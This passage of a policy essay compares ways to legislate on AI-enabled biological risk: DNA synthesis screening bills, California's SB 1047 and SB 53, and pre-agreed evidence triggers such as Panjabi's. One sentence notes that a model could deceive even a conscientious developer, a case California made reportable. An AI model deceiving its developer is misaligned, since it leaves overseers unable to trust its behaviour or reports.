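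The sponsors partly prepared for this. The Commerce Department would have to update the rules at least every two years and could add sequences to the list quickly. NIST would study software that predicts what an unfamiliar sequence does. The sponsors also describe screening as a "stopgap" until the government has a broader strategy.

Senator Cotton's office says the bill has support from DNA suppliers, including Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. OpenAI supports it too, according to the national biotechnology commission's June newsletter (NSCEB, 2026). But the bill has not advanced since 29 January, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee (BillTrack50, 2026). A related House bill, introduced on 31 August, is also in committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). A narrower bill on technical standards for screening passed the House in July (BillTrack50, *Nucleic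 Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2025).

Despite broad agreement that a law is sensible, Congress has not voted on one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) identifies congressional gridlock as an obstacle, along with the risk that the regulated companies will gain too much influence over the rules. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the new Congress to merge the two broader bills and pass the result early in its term.

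### Three ways to legislate under uncertainty

These texts take three approaches. The first is to assume that certain AI models are dangerous and restrict them. SB 1047 comes closest to this, although AI developers would still have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable. The second, used in SB 53 and the laws modelled on it, is to require companies to measure the danger and report it. The third, used in the Cotton-Klobuchar bill, is to protect against misuse whether or not it involves AI. Biden's order combined the last two approaches by including both reporting by AI companies and DNA screening.

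If the warnings overstate the danger, a law that assumes danger does the most harm, because it delays useful models or keeps them off the market. It may also prevent people from learning that the warnings were wrong, since nobody can observe how the public would have used an unreleased model. If the danger is worse than the warnings suggest, such a law offers the best protection, provided it covers the right models. Newsom doubted that SB 1047 covered the right ones. A threshold based on computing power could restrict a harmless chatbot and miss a small biological design tool.

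Reporting laws waste much less if the warnings are exaggerated. Companies pay for tests and paperwork, and the results may show that the danger is smaller than people feared. But these laws provide weak protection if the warnings are too mild. Under SB 53, a company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but SB 53 does not give officials a general power to stop a release they consider too dangerous. If the company has already published the model's weights, a report can't undo the release.

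DNA screening is useful even if chatbots never help anyone make a weapon, because a trained scientist with bad intentions also has to obtain materials. If AI turns out to be more dangerous than expected, screening becomes more important, at least until AI-designed sequences get past it. Its main limitation is that it protects only one part of the supply chain. It does nothing about ordinary toxic chemicals or cyberattacks, which need their own safeguards, such as faster repairs to vulnerable software.

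On present evidence, Congress has a stronger case for the DNA bill than for a general ban on releasing powerful models. People who disagree about AI can support the bill for different reasons, and it would do little harm if fears about AI proved exaggerated. There is also a good case for reporting laws, which could produce evidence that legislators lack. But if a future model can help many more people make a biological weapon, neither measure would keep it off the market. Legislators could prepare by deciding now what evidence would justify a restriction.

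### Triggers agreed in advance

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, used this approach in 2023. Bird flu had infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village and killed the daughter, and the national security adviser asked him whether to tell the president immediately. Panjabi (2026) recalls in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that officials had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases, so he recommended waiting.

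Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with an action:

- If someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement, independent evaluators should test models before release.
- If someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory, biological design tools should have watermarks and tracing.
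- If AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work, the government should expand screening at DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines.

His triggers concern what people can do with a model's answers to dangerous questions about biology, which is closer to the danger than most claims that have reached Congress. He deliberately did not count an answer alone as a trigger.

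But the first two actions should not wait for their triggers. Without independent tests, officials may never learn that a beginner has overcome the experimental problems, and without tracing, they may not know that AI designed a sequence. The third trigger needs a number, because people will disagree about what "substantially" means. One of the thresholds in Righetti's risk model is a more precise trigger. It is met if a trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza.

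Any trigger also depends on honest measurement. A company that would lose money by delaying a model has reasons to choose an easy test, recruit participants who use AI badly, or revise its threshold as a model approaches it. Panjabi criticises the White House Accord on Superintelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in October 2026, for largely letting companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on, so he wants independent evaluators. A model could also mislead even a conscientious company, and California's legislators made certain cases of a model deceiving its developer reportable incidents.

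Even honest evaluators would need a rule for unclear results. Suppose a law restricted models only after a statistically significant result. If AI doubled the odds of success, a trial the size of Active Site's would still fail to trigger restrictions nearly two times out of three. If the law instead restricted models unless a trial could rule out a doubling of the success rate, Active Site's result would have triggered restrictions. The people with AI did slightly worse than those without it, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

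The same evidence could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic took on the burden itself in 2025, when it added safeguards because it could not rule out that its model needed them. Legislators who want triggers would have to decide who has the burden, how large a trial must be, and who will run it before the results arrive.
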